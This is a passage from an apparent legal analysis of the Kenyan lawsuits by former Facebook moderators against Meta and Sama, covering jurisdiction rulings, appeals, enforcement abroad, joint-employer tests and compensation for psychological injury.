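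Motaung then told the court that he had looked for Meta's offices in Kenya without success and had sent the papers by international courier and email, according to Mwanaspoti's *Meta faults Kenya court's nod to case filed by South African*. Meta replied that no law gave the court jurisdiction over it outside Kenya. In January 2024, twenty months after Motaung filed his petition, Gakeri granted leave. He noted that Motaung accepted having a written contract with Sama but wanted to prove that the Meta companies were "significant actors" in what happened to him, as Mwananchi reported. Once served, the Meta companies had 21 days to enter an appearance.

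### Meta's objections to the mass dismissal case

At the start of the case, the lawyers for Arendse's group asked for leave to serve Meta abroad. On 20 March 2023, after hearing only their side, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi allowed them to do so in the United States and Ireland by courier and email. Four days later, Meta applied to have the claims against it struck out.

Meta argued that it was not present, domiciled or trading in Kenya, so a Kenyan court had no power over it. It also argued that the moderators had employment contracts only with Sama. The Employment and Labour Relations Court hears employment disputes, so it could not hear a claim against Meta if Meta was not an employer. This second argument would have let Meta win the central dispute before anyone gave evidence about it.

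Nderi dismissed the application on 20 April 2023. He reasoned that a court acts outside its territory only if the alleged violations took place outside it, and the moderators alleged violations in Kenya. He added that it did not matter whether the violations took place in a physical or a virtual space. On this reasoning, the Kenyan court can hear a complaint from a moderator who works in Nairobi using software that Meta runs from another country.

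This point could matter again in the separate suit that 30 former workers filed in 2026. Muthoni reports that one of them, called MAE in the court papers, says the material he labelled was stored on servers in Frankfurt and alleges that the companies arranged this to leave workers without recourse. If other judges follow Nderi, the location of the servers would not keep such a case out of Kenyan courts.

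Meta's argument about contracts failed because Meta raised it as a preliminary objection, which has to rest on law alone and must assume that the other side's facts are correct. The moderators said that Meta owned the platform on which they worked, sent them the posts they reviewed, set their performance measures and supervised them every day. Meta disputed this but had filed no sworn evidence. Nderi also held that someone with control over a worker can violate the worker's rights without a contract between them. Whether Meta had such control was a question for the trial.

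Nothias regards Meta's challenges largely as a way to stall. Kenyan law is also unsettled, which adds to the delay. Nderi called his court's jurisdiction "in flux and a moving target" and complained that almost every other case in his court began with such a challenge. He urged the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

### The Court of Appeal's judgment

Meta appealed against both rulings. Three judges of Kenya's Court of Appeal heard the appeals together in May 2024, and the court dismissed both on 20 September in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024).

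Meta had a good argument in Motaung's case because Gakeri had said he was not satisfied that he had jurisdiction, and a court without jurisdiction is supposed to stop. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer for the moderators in both cases, replied that the point no longer mattered because Motaung had since obtained leave and served the papers. She also argued that a company can do business in a country without an office there, citing an Australian decision about Valve, an American company that had no office in Australia but earned significant revenue from its many online customers there.

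Meta answered that a foreign company can trade in Kenya only after complying with the Companies Act, and that Motaung had never appealed against Gakeri's finding that he had not proved any such trade. But registration is a duty as well as a sign of presence. If a company counts as present only once it has registered, it could do business in Kenya without registering and then use its failure to register to stay out of court.

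The judges held that three questions of fact had to be decided at a full hearing: whether Meta did virtual business in Kenya, whether the alleged violations took place there, and whether Meta employed the moderators. Kenyan courts strike out a claim at an early stage only if it is plainly hopeless, and the judges did not think these claims were.

Leaving jurisdiction to be decided at trial is hard on a defendant with a good objection, who challenges jurisdiction early to avoid a trial in the wrong country. Meta may now have to go through the trial to find out whether it should have been sued in Kenya. The judges said that even sworn evidence from Meta would not have changed the result, because the disputed facts were so central to the case. But if the court had decided the question on written arguments alone, the moderators could have lost before seeing any of the evidence about who supervised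 them. That evidence bears on both jurisdiction and liability, and the companies hold much of it.

### "Can be sued" and "is liable"

The 2024 judgment lets the moderators take their case against Meta to trial. It does not establish that Meta employed them, made them ill or owes them anything. The trial judge could still find that Meta had no control over their work, or even that it had no relevant business in Kenya, and dismiss the claims against it.

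Reports often confuse being open to a lawsuit with being liable. TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* said the judgment meant that Meta "can be held liable" for how the moderators were treated. That is true only in the sense that a court might find Meta liable after a trial. NTV Kenya's headline, *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*, is closer to what the judges decided.

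An earlier ruling on interim measures caused even more confusion. In June 2023, before any trial, Justice Byram Ongaya described Meta as the moderators' true employer, and Foxglove wrote in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that Facebook was therefore "legally responsible for these workers". The Court of Appeal set aside Ongaya's orders on the day it dismissed Meta's appeals, because he had made final orders at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The judges considered it unfair to Sama and Meta to make such orders before hearing their side, as Muthoni (2024) reported in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*.

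### Mediation and delay

While the appeals were pending, the two sides in the mass dismissal case tried to settle. In August 2023 they agreed to confidential mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, and had 21 days to reach a deal. The talks overran and collapsed in October, as ABC News reported in *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, said that the companies "were buying time", because they repeatedly asked for extensions and then refused to accept responsibility. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot check her account against what each side offered.

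A settlement would have spared the moderators years of litigation and the problem of collecting money abroad, and it would have spared Meta a judgment that workers elsewhere could cite. But Meta had little reason to settle quickly while its appeals might still end its part in both cases. The moderators went back to court and asked it to hold Meta in contempt over unpaid wages. Nderi refused in December 2023, finding no deliberate breach of the court's order, DW reported.

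Nderi was due to give rulings in both petitions on 12 February 2026, almost 17 months after the appeal judgment. The court postponed them without naming a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). Naftali Wambalo, one of the petitioners, said the repeated delays added to the psychological harm from the job. The petitioners considered asking the chief justice to intervene. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted a Capital News report under a new headline that described the postponement as "delaying trial", which suggests the rulings would have settled preliminary matters, not the cases themselves.

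On 27 April allAfrica reported that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama. The one-sentence summary in Ground News' *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026) doesn't mention damages, an order or a finding about who employed the moderators, so it is unclear what they won.

Later reports make it unlikely that this was a final judgment against Meta. In August Muthoni described the older group's claims as allegations and mentioned no judgment on them. He also noted that Meta, in its responses to the petition, denies that it was an employer and says it cannot be sued in Kenya. In mid-November Ngugi still described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta could avoid responsibility for workers it had never formally employed. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation focused on technology companies in Africa, was still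 calling for the workers to be compensated.

The April ruling most likely settled a preliminary matter in the moderators' favour, perhaps the one the court had postponed in February. If so, the court had still not ruled on liability in either petition at the start of December 2026, more than four and a half years after Motaung filed his.

The dispute has also become political. It came to the attention of Kenya's president, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), an Italian translation of an article on technology companies' growing presence in Kenyan state institutions. Gathimba argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side.

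### Collecting the money

Both petitions accuse the companies of violating rights "jointly and severally", and Arendse's group asks for most of its damages on the same basis. If the court awarded damages this way, each moderator could collect their full award from any one of the companies liable for it. Sama is now in liquidation, and Meta, if also held liable, could owe whatever Sama failed to pay.

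If moderators won a judgment against a Meta company, the easiest assets to collect from would be those in Kenya. Courts can generally seize a debtor's local property, and they can often order anyone who owes the debtor money to pay the creditor instead. If Kenyan advertisers owed that company for ads, the moderators could try to claim those payments. But advertisers who pay in advance owe nothing, and Meta says it has no presence in Kenya, so a large award would probably have to come from assets abroad.

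A Kenyan court cannot seize a bank account in California, so the moderators would have to ask an American court to recognise the judgment. Recognition is mostly a matter of state law. Under a California statute, the state's courts generally recognise a foreign money judgment if it is final and enforceable in the country that issued it. They must refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant, and they may refuse on other grounds, such as fraud or a conflict with public policy.

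California's statute lists connections that are enough to establish a foreign court's jurisdiction, including a business office in the foreign country, if the claim arose from business done through that office, and a voluntary appearance in court for a purpose other than disputing jurisdiction. Being a "necessary or proper party" to a case against a local vendor is not on the list, although a California judge may accept other connections. A client sued in Kenya on that basis alone may therefore not have to pay the judgment in California.

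Enforcing a Kenyan judgment in Ireland poses a similar problem. The rules under which European Union countries enforce each other's judgments do not cover Kenyan ones. The moderators would instead sue in Dublin at common law for the unpaid award as a debt. They would have to show that the judgment was final and for a fixed sum. Irish courts have also traditionally asked whether the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its courts' jurisdiction.

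The question the Court of Appeal left for trial could therefore decide whether the moderators ever receive any money. Mutemi told the appeal judges that Meta had key staff in Kenya and paid digital service tax there. If she proves this at trial, it would help answer an objection in California or Dublin that the Kenyan court lacked jurisdiction, although a judge there would not have to accept the Kenyan court's own view on that point.

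Meta must also decide how much of the case to contest. If it disputes only jurisdiction, it keeps its best defence against enforcement abroad but risks losing in Nairobi without having answered the evidence. If it calls witnesses and fights the whole case, it might win, but the moderators could argue that it has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

Some of the orders Arendse's group wants would be difficult to enforce abroad even if Meta conceded jurisdiction. The group has asked the court to reinstate the moderators and to require the same mental health support in Nairobi as at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park and Dublin. The Californian statute and the Irish common law rule cover only money judgments, so neither would help enforce these orders. The group also wants the companies to pay for lifelong treatment. A fixed sum for that treatment would be easier to enforce abroad than an order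 to pay future bills.

An award could be worth much less to petitioners than its face value. Suppose a court awards 1 million shillings to each of the 183 listed petitioners, and Sama's liquidation pays a tenth of it. Each is still owed 900,000 shillings. If the chance of collecting this from Meta abroad is 40%, the remaining claim is worth 360,000 shillings on average. If the foreign lawsuit costs 18.3 million shillings, each petitioner's share is 100,000, which cancels out the 100,000 received from Sama and leaves the whole award worth about 360,000. A moderator who won the same award alone would have to spend 18.3 million shillings to pursue 900,000, and would give up unless an organisation such as Foxglove paid for the lawsuit.

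## Deciding who the employer is

To recover anything from Meta, the moderators must prove that it owed them a legal duty. The most direct way is to prove that Meta was their employer, because Kenyan law makes employers responsible for pay, notice, redundancy and much of workplace safety. The moderators could also claim negligence, but some of the remedies they want, including getting their jobs back, make little sense against anyone but an employer.

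### Kenya's definition and the earlier cases

Kenya's Employment Act 2007 defines an employer as a person, public body or company that has "entered into a contract of service to employ any individual". The definition also includes that employer's "agent, foreman, manager or factor" (a factor is an old term for a commercial agent). A contract of service can be oral or written, express or implied. Meta could therefore be the employer even though the paperwork doesn't name it, but a court would still have to find some contract between Meta and the moderators.

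The words about agents make an employer's agent an employer too, so if Meta hired people through Sama, both companies would owe them an employer's duties. They do not make a vendor's client an employer, so they help the moderators' case against Meta only if the court finds that Sama was hiring on Meta's behalf and not on its own account.

Kenyan courts accept outsourcing as lawful, but they check whether it really happened. A union that had recruited 259 workers wanted Abyssinia Iron & Steel to recognise it, but the company claimed that it had outsourced all its employees to a firm called Jokali Handling Services, leaving none for the union to represent. The trial judge found that Abyssinia had outsourced no one and still employed them all, according to the Kenya Court of Appeal's *Abyssinia Iron & Steel Limited v. Kenya Engineering Workers Union* (2016). Abyssinia appealed, so the finding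 is better evidence of how a trial judge approached the question than of settled law.

In *Opige v Bollore Africa Logistics* (2022), by contrast, the court held that the labour contractor was the sole employer. The contractor admitted that it employed the claimants, the claimants' own witness agreed, and the court could read the outsourcing agreement.

Justice Ongaya applied this law to Meta in the Kenya Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). He took his main test from *Cable & Wireless v Muscat* (2006), an English case about a man who worked for a telecoms company through an agency. The judges in that case held that employment requires an obligation to provide paid work, an obligation to do it, and control, and that the pay can pass through a third party. Ongaya also quoted a Kenyan tax case, *Everret Aviation v Kenya Revenue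 Authority* (2013), in which the judge said that control was "no longer conclusive" and that the documents and the method of payment were critical. A test based on control favours the moderators, but one based on documents and payment favours Meta, because the moderators' contracts and payslips came from Sama.

### The June 2023 ruling

Arendse's group had asked for an order stopping the redundancies until the trial. Ongaya decided he first needed to know who employed the moderators, and concluded that Meta was their "primary or principal" employer.

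Ongaya relied above all on Meta's software. The moderators used a Meta system called SRT, and Sama admitted that they could not do the job outside it. By their account, SRT sent them each post, measured their accuracy and average handling time, and recorded their time away from the screen, including bathroom breaks. Sama's managers copied the results onto payslips, which included performance pay. Meta also wrote the standards that moderators applied. Ongaya reasoned that Meta owned the work, provided a "digital workspace" for it, supervised the workers through the software and paid them through Sama.

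That left Sama with recruitment, training, the office and personnel management. Ongaya called Sama "merely the agent, foreman, manager or factor" of Meta. He described Majorel, the incoming vendor, the same way. An agent counts as an employer under the Act, so the moderators could hold both the vendor and the client responsible.

The lack of an outsourcing contract in evidence also counted against Meta. Annpeace Alwala, a Sama executive, explained that Meta had contracted with Sama's parent company, which subcontracted the moderation to the Kenyan company. Nobody produced either contract. Ongaya accepted that Meta could outsource the work but held that it had to show how the contract divided an employer's duties. Without that evidence, he left those duties with Meta. This was his main reason for treating the case differently from *Opige*. It suggests that Meta could improve its position at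 trial by disclosing its contract with Sama's parent, if the terms are favourable.

The finding affected the redundancies because, under the Act, a job is redundant only if the employee's services are superfluous. Sama's moderation work had ended, but Meta's was continuing in another vendor's office. Ongaya found no genuine reason for the dismissals and blocked them. He also extended contracts that were about to expire and barred Meta from moving the work to Majorel unless the existing moderators kept their jobs.

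The evidence was weaker than these orders suggest. Sama swore that its own managers tracked the work and that it did not discipline people for low speed or volume. Mahlet Yilma Lemma, an Ethiopian moderator, swore that she had to handle 500 to 1,000 posts a day in no more than 60 seconds each. Sama called this impossible because 1,000 posts at that speed would take more than 16 hours. But Lemma also said moderators watched only the first and last 15 seconds of a video. At 30 seconds a post, 1,000 posts would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, so 1,000 posts a day is barely possible and 500 is plausible. SRT's logs could show how many posts she handled and how quickly, but Ongaya did not have them.

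Ongaya also had no sworn evidence from Meta. The company filed a statement by one of its lawyers on 9 May 2023, but the statement was dated as sworn on 8 June. Meta called this a clerical mistake. Ongaya excluded the statement because the date raised doubt about whether the lawyer had appeared before a notary, although he noted that it mostly made legal points that Meta's lawyers had argued anyway. He also excluded two statements from Majorel because the advocate who took them had no current practising certificate.

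The hiring documents gave Ongaya the least support. He pointed out that one moderator's job offer did not identify her employer. But the letter extending her contract referred to Samasource Delivery Center, and a senior director of Sama's Kenyan company signed it. Ongaya read this as the signature of Meta's agent, but it would fit at least as well if Sama was extending its own employee's contract.

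### The order for medical care

Ongaya also ordered Meta and Sama to provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care" in place of "wellness counselling". He drew partly on Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act 2007, which imposes duties on whoever occupies a workplace, whether or not they own it. Meta denied any presence in Nairobi, but he held that the company owned and occupied the digital workspace and had to protect the people working there.

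This reasoning could apply to a client even if a court decided that the vendor was the only employer. But it stretches the language of a statute written for physical places. The Act defines an owner as the person who receives the rents or profits of premises. Ongaya said the law might need improvement to cover digital work, and he told several public bodies to review it and report back.

Sama said it already provided accredited counsellors, with sessions scheduled every two weeks, and medical cover of 1 million shillings for inpatient treatment and 50,000 for outpatient. The moderators replied that the counsellors were not psychologists and that the outpatient limit was too low for psychiatric care. Ongaya took the counselling as a sign that Sama knew the work was hazardous, although Sama denied that the job had made anyone ill.

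His medical evidence was a psychiatrist's letter about Lemma, which linked her insomnia to her changing hours of sleep. She had asked Sama for day shifts but, by her account, got them for only a week. The letter is therefore at least as much evidence of a hazard in the shift schedule, which Sama controlled, as of harm from the posts that Meta supplied.

### What the Court of Appeal left

Sama, Meta and Majorel appealed. In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), three judges of the Kenya Court of Appeal set aside the whole ruling, which they found too final for an interim stage, and dismissed the moderators' application.

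Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, argued that nobody could appeal against the finding about Meta because it was an observation that did not appear in the final orders. The judges answered that such a finding could still prejudice the trial. They also rejected the order for medical care, because the central questions for the hearing included whether the moderators were ill and why.

The 2023 finding therefore has no legal force, but the appeal judges did not decide that it was wrong. They declined to rule on who the employer was or whether the redundancies were lawful. Mutemi can make the same argument at trial with fuller evidence. When Foxglove celebrated the 2023 ruling, it acknowledged that a judge would still have to confirm it at the main hearing. By December 2023, nine months before the appeal judgment, its director was telling reporters that Meta could "no longer hide behind outsourcers",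 DW reported.

At trial, Meta will probably argue, as Majorel's lawyer did on appeal, that Ongaya misapplied *Muscat*, because there is no need to imply a contract with Meta when Sama accepts that it was the employer. This is a serious problem for the moderators. English courts imply a contract between a worker and a client only when it is necessary to explain how the parties behaved, and a contract with Sama can explain most of what happened in Nairobi. The moderators' best reply is that the Sama contract cannot explain why Meta's system managed individual workers, if they can prove that it did.

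Kenyan judges are willing to look beyond the wording of a contract. On 24 July 2026 the Court of Appeal held that health workers in Embu County were permanent staff, although the county had kept them on repeated short-term contracts. Oraro (2026), a Kenyan law firm, describes the decision as a ruling on what happens when an employment relationship differs from the form set out in the contract. The news site Khusoko explains that the Employment Act treats casual workers as regular employees after a month of continuous work, or if the work cannot reasonably be expected to be finished within three months.

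The Embu decision could help moderators whose vendor keeps renewing their one-year contracts, but it does not help a court decide which of two companies employed them. The judges also rejected the union's claims of discrimination and unequal pay for lack of evidence. Moderators who want a court to disregard their contracts' terms will need detailed proof of what each company did.

### The argument that Meta was only a buyer

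Meta's best argument is that it bought a service in the way companies usually do, by specifying the work and checking the results. A supermarket that orders sandwiches under its own brand may set the recipe, inspect the factory and reject bad batches, but it does not employ the people who make them. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, because if specifications and quality checks were enough to create employment, nearly every large company would employ its suppliers' staff.

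Meta can then say that moderation is a product of the same kind, because it buys a decision on each post under its own rules. It has to write those rules, and it has to measure accuracy because a wrong decision is a defective product. It also has good reasons to insist on its own software, since the posts may contain private information and a decision takes effect only on its platform. These reasons explain much of what Ongaya relied on. He treated Meta's ownership of the work as evidence of employment, but every client owns the work it outsources.

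The comparison is less convincing for time records. Unlike an accuracy score, which measures the decisions Meta bought, a log of bathroom breaks records what the worker does. The log could still have an innocent purpose if Meta paid by the hour and wanted to check the bill. A court would need to know what Meta did with the information. If Meta told Sama that a particular moderator was too slow, or changed that person's bonus, it was managing staff. If only Sama's managers acted on the numbers, Meta can argue that it merely supplied the tool for recording time.

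A client's money ultimately funds the wages of any vendor's staff, so this alone is weak evidence that the client employs them. But the moderators also say that Meta paid Sama according to each person's performance. If the invoices confirm this, Meta was doing more than paying for a service.

The buyer's argument also depends on someone else having acted as the employer. Sama says it recruited the moderators, ran the payroll, set the conditions of leave and paid for foreign workers' flights home. Lemma's evidence partly supports this, because she took her request for day shifts to her Sama team leader. But Sama also admitted moving the moderators' last day from 28 February to 31 March 2023 at Meta's request, to give the new vendor time to set up. Meta could therefore affect when the jobs ended, although any customer who extends an order has some similar power.

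The argument refutes the idea that a rulebook and quality checks alone make a client an employer. But it does not address the moderators' claim that Meta used its software to manage individual people, which they have yet to prove at trial.

### Three ways to organise the work

Three hypothetical contracts show the difference. In the first, a client sends 10,000 passages to a vendor with written definitions and a deadline. The vendor decides who reads each passage, at what speed and for how long, and returns the finished labels. The client rejects the batch if too many labels are wrong. This client has a strong argument that it is not the workers' employer, because it may not even know their names. OpenAI says it set no productivity targets for Sama, and if so, their contracts were close to this one.

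Suppose the client's software chooses each worker's next item, sets a time limit and reports who falls behind, while the vendor hires the workers and decides how to respond to a poor score. The Nairobi moderators describe a similar arrangement, and a Kenyan court could decide such a case either way. Ongaya's approach would probably make the client an employer. A judge who followed Majorel's reading of *Muscat* would ask whether the vendor still had real decisions to make. If every score led automatically to a warning or a pay cut, the vendor's managers would mostly be passing on the client's decisions.

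If the client also approves each new recruit and can order a dismissal, it becomes very hard to describe it as only a buyer, because it decides who has a job as well as how they do it. Refusing someone access to its users' data for security reasons need not amount to dismissal, since a vendor with other customers can move that person to another project. This would have been difficult at Sama, because Meta was its only moderation client and Sama said that its other main work, labelling data for AI, required different qualifications. Removing a moderator from Meta's work could therefore have meant dismissal in practice.

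If courts find that clients employ these workers, that could also push clients to let vendors set the queues and time limits. The workers might then face the same pressure from a vendor with less money, and have a weaker claim against the client.

### Tests in the United States, Spain and Germany

Kenya's definition of an employer is based on a contract, so a worker who wants to hold a client responsible has to find a contract with that client. The rules in the table depend more directly on what each company did.

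| Rule | What a court or agency asks | What follows from a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Employment Act | Did the client make a contract of service with the worker, even an implied one, directly or through an agent? | The client owes an employer's duties on pay, notice, redundancy and unfair dismissal. |
| US, federal wage law | In one common test: who can hire and fire, controls schedules and conditions, sets pay and keeps employment records? | Both companies are liable for unpaid minimum wages and overtime. |
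| US, federal union law | Does the client have substantial, direct and immediate control over essential terms such as pay, hours, hiring or supervision? | The client may have to bargain with the workers' union. |
| Spain, Workers' Statute, article 43 | Does the vendor merely supply people, lack its own organisation or equipment, or fail to act as the employer? | Both companies are liable for wages and social security, and the worker can choose a permanent job with either. |
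| Germany, temporary employment law | Do the workers fit into the client's organisation and follow its instructions, without a licensed and openly declared supply of labour? | The law creates an employment contract with the client, unless the worker formally chooses to stay with the vendor. |

American law makes it easier for a worker to have two employers at once. The federal wage statute defines "employ" to include letting someone work, which covers more than contractual employment. But courts in different parts of the country use different tests, and a company found to be an employer under one statute may not be one under another. For example, a moderator could show that the client owed overtime but fail to show that it had to negotiate with a union.

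Under the 2020 rule of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces union law, a client has direct control if it assigns individual workers their schedules and tasks, but not if it only describes the work it wants done. Using a system that sends each post to a named moderator could count as direct control, although a client might reply that the vendor had already decided who would be on shift.

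Workers can win a joint-employer claim too late to benefit from it. In 2023 the US National Labor Relations Board treated Google as a joint employer, alongside Cognizant, of contract workers on YouTube Music in Texas. Google and Cognizant challenged the orders, and the contract between the two companies ended during the case. A federal appeals court then set the orders aside as moot.

Spanish law focuses on the vendor. A real business with its own managers and equipment can take on outsourced work, but only a licensed temporary employment agency can lend workers to a client. Having an office is not enough if the vendor leaves the client to direct the work. In the second hypothetical contract, a Spanish court would ask whether the vendor's team leaders made decisions or only enforced targets from the client's system. A worker who wins can choose a job with the client on the same terms as its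 comparable staff, with seniority from the start of the unlawful supply. Spanish courts generally require the worker to claim this while the supply continues or in a challenge to the dismissal, so a moderator who waits too long after a redundancy may lose the choice.

When a contract differs from how the companies actually work together, German courts look at how they work together. The courts also make a distinction that Meta's argument depends on: a customer may give instructions about the result it is buying, but if it directs when and how individual workers do their jobs, it may be using borrowed labour. A rule that defines hate speech is an instruction about the result. Setting a daily queue and a time limit for a named worker looks more like management, especially if the customer's own staff can change them without going through the vendor.

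The first hypothetical contract would probably not make the client an employer under any of these rules, and the third would put the client at serious risk of being found one under all of them. The rules differ more in the remedies they offer than in whom they treat as the employer. A Kenyan moderator who proves that Meta was the employer can seek compensation or reinstatement, but cannot choose between the two companies as Spanish law allows. Neither the Spanish nor the German statute would normally apply to work done in Nairobi.

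### Collective agreements and outsourced workers

A Kenyan ruling of June 2026 may let some outsourced workers get better terms at a client's workplace without proving that the client employs them. On 11 June the Employment and Labour Relations Court decided a case involving a plantation workers' union, an outsourcing firm and a company that The Standard calls Raya Vipingo Limited, probably the sisal grower Rea Vipingo. The court held that outsourced workers can join a union and benefit from the collective agreement at the workplace where they are deployed. Workers who don't join can also get the negotiated terms by paying the union an agency fee.

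This could make a large difference to pay. Francis Atwoli, head of the union federation COTU, complained that some outsourced workers earn half as much as permanent colleagues with the same job and education, according to Eastleigh Voice's *COTU backs High Court decision allowing outsourced workers to unionise*. The ruling also extends collective agreements further than usual. Under Kenya's Labour Relations Act, an agreement binds the employer who made it and that employer's unionisable employees, which would ordinarily exclude people on a contractor's payroll.

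Both news reports rely on Atwoli's account, and he has an interest in a broad reading. Eastleigh Voice quotes him as saying that labour legislation specifically includes outsourced labour, but The Standard reports that COTU will seek an amendment to recognise such labour explicitly. The amendment would hardly be necessary if the law were already clear, so the right probably depends on the court's interpretation, which a higher court could reject.

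The ruling probably does not cover moderators who work in a vendor's own building. Agency workers on a plantation normally work on the grower's land, beside the grower's own employees. The moderators in Arendse's case worked at Sama's office on Mombasa Road in Nairobi. If "workplace" means the building, the relevant agreement would be between Sama and a union. That could help agency staff working beside Sama's own employees, but it would not give anyone Meta's terms.

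The moderators could argue that their real workplace was Meta's software, as Ongaya held in 2023. The Court of Appeal has since set his ruling aside, so another judge would have to accept the argument. Even then, the moderators would need a collective agreement to rely on. Meta says it has no presence in Kenya, so there may be no local staff whose negotiated pay a court could extend to them. An agreement covering Meta employees in another country would be a poor substitute.

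The Standard expects the ruling to affect agriculture, manufacturing, security and cleaning, where contractors' staff often work on the client's site. If courts limit it to on-site staff, clients will have another reason to keep outsourced moderators off their own premises.

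## Proving and compensating psychological injury in Kenya

A moderator who proves that Meta was an employer must still prove an injury, show that the work caused it and identify a law that provides compensation. Kenya's workplace injury laws differ in how much compensation they provide, how soon a worker must claim and whether the worker can claim against the client. A lawsuit for damages offers the most compensation, but a worker may not be able to bring one against an employer. Proving that Meta was an employer could therefore reduce what a moderator receives for illness.

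### A claim under the Work Injury Benefits Act

Kenya's *Work Injury Benefits Act* (Kenya Law, 2007) sets up a no-fault scheme under which an employee who has an accident at work or contracts a disease from the work can claim from the employer. Suppose a moderator who earned 60,000 shillings a month, Motaung's salary at Sama, leaves in March 2023, and a psychiatrist diagnoses the moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in April 2024.

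She must give written notice to her last employer as soon as possible and notify the Director of Occupational Safety and Health Services, the official who runs the scheme. The employer then has 14 days to report the disease to the Director, even if it believes the disease is unrelated to the job. Failure to report is an offence. The doctor who made the diagnosis also has 14 days to send the Director a report, and the Director can require her to see another doctor.

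She has twelve months to lodge the claim. For an accident, the period runs from the day it happened. For a disease, the Act generally counts from the first diagnosis, which would give her until April 2025, two years after she left the job. An employer might argue that her injury was instead an accident that happened on the day she watched a particular killing, because the time limit would then have expired earlier.

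The Director decides how much compensation the injured worker receives. According to the law firm ALN, courts used to assess these claims, and the Law Society of Kenya challenged the transfer of that power to the Director. Nation's *I'm on contract, got injured at work; can my employer compensate?* explains that the Supreme Court upheld the Act in December 2019. Either side has 60 days to object to a decision. The Director must answer within 14 days, and the objector then has 30 days to appeal to the labour court.

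Collecting an award can take much longer. The Act has no procedure for enforcing one, so workers take unpaid awards to the labour court, according to *Karanja v Master Star Co Ltd & another* (Kenya Law, 2025). A judge in another case published by Kenya Law held that they have 12 years to do so. A worker named Kinyua won an award of 1.8 million shillings in November 2022 and was still seeking payment in the labour court in 2026, according to The Standard's *KTDA to compensate employee Sh1.8m over workplace injuries*.

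### What the scheme would pay for mental illness

For a permanent disability, the basic formula is

compensation = 96 × monthly earnings × degree of disablement

The hypothetical moderator would receive 5.76 million shillings, or about $45,000, if her disablement were total, and 2.3 million if it were 40%, subject to limits set by the government. The Act sets the degree of disablement at 60% for the loss of a hand and 100% for total blindness. It lists no percentage for any mental illness, so a doctor would have to choose one consistent with those for physical injuries.

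If she were likely to recover, she would instead receive her normal earnings for up to twelve months while she could not work, at most 720,000 shillings. The employer would also have to pay reasonable medical expenses. Treatment helps many people with PTSD, so this smaller payment may be more realistic. A moderator who was ill but kept earning the same salary might receive only the medical expenses.

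The Act does not mention mental illness. Its list of occupational diseases includes lead poisoning, anthrax and tuberculosis. If a worker has a listed disease and did the kind of work specified for it, the law presumes that the job caused it. But the Act also covers "any other disease" that arose from the employment. A psychiatric disorder is a disease in the ordinary medical sense, so the better reading is that it qualifies, although the worker has to prove that the job caused it. This reading appears to be untested, and an employer could argue that Parliament wrote the schedules with bodily injuries in mind.

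Now that Sama is in liquidation, the scheme has the advantage that a moderator with an award might be able to collect from Sama's insurer, because every employer must insure its liability under the Act. The compulsory policy does not have to cover damages for negligence or breaches of constitutional rights. An employer that doesn't insure faces up to three months in prison or a fine of up to 100,000 shillings, which is less than two months of the hypothetical moderator's salary.

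### The exclusivity bar and the client

Section 16 of the Act bars employees from suing their employer for damages over an occupational accident or disease that causes disablement. If PTSD from moderation is an occupational disease, the moderator can claim from Sama under the scheme but can't sue it for negligence. If it isn't, the moderator can't claim under the scheme, but the bar on suing should not apply. Sama could try to block a lawsuit by arguing that the illness falls under the Act, but that argument would support the moderator's claim to the Director.

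Section 17, however, lets a worker claim under the scheme and also sue anyone other than the employer who is liable for the injury. The court takes account of any compensation already paid. If Meta was only Sama's customer, as it maintains, such a lawsuit is the clearest way to hold it liable for the illness. Sama's insurer could also sue Meta to recover what it had paid a moderator.

The Act's definition of an employer includes "a principal", but the Act does not define that term. Meta could argue that it covers a client that outsources work. Meta could also claim the protection of the bar if the moderators proved that it was their employer. The moderators' lawyers can plead employment and negligence as alternatives, but Meta cannot be both the employer and a third party.

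### Suing in negligence

To win a negligence case against Meta, a moderator would need to prove that she has a recognised psychiatric illness and that the company should have taken precautions it didn't take. She could point to decisions that Meta controlled, such as which posts reached her and whether the software blurred them. The time allowed for each post could also matter. Moderators had 70 seconds at first and later 50, according to medical reports filed in court and described in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026).

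Meta might rely on *Alcock* (1991), an English case in which relatives of people at the Hillsborough football disaster could not recover for the shock of seeing it on television. English decisions can persuade a Kenyan judge but do not bind one. The comparison is also weak because moderators are sent the footage and required to watch it, rather than coming across it by chance. *I've Seen Enough* explains that the standard American psychiatric diagnostic manual similarly excludes exposure through electronic media as a cause of PTSD unless the exposure is part of a person's work.

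The companies could also argue that moderators knew what the job involved and accepted the risk. Motaung alleges that the job adverts gave no warning of the extreme content, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Another moderator told the court that his interview was mostly about getting to know him. According to Muthoni, that moderator watched Boko Haram fighters make five bound men dig their own graves before killing them on his first day. He stayed because he did not want to lose the job. A clear warning would improve the companies' position, but a worker who accepts an unpleasant job does not normally accept carelessness by the people who run it. An agreement to give up benefits under the injury scheme is void.

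Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the older group's claims and say they had professionals at the workplace to look after moderators' mental health. Sama called Motaung's allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". Meta declined to comment directly on his lawsuit but has said it takes its responsibility to content reviewers "seriously". Providing counselling is evidence that a company took some care, but a court would also have to consider whether it was adequate.

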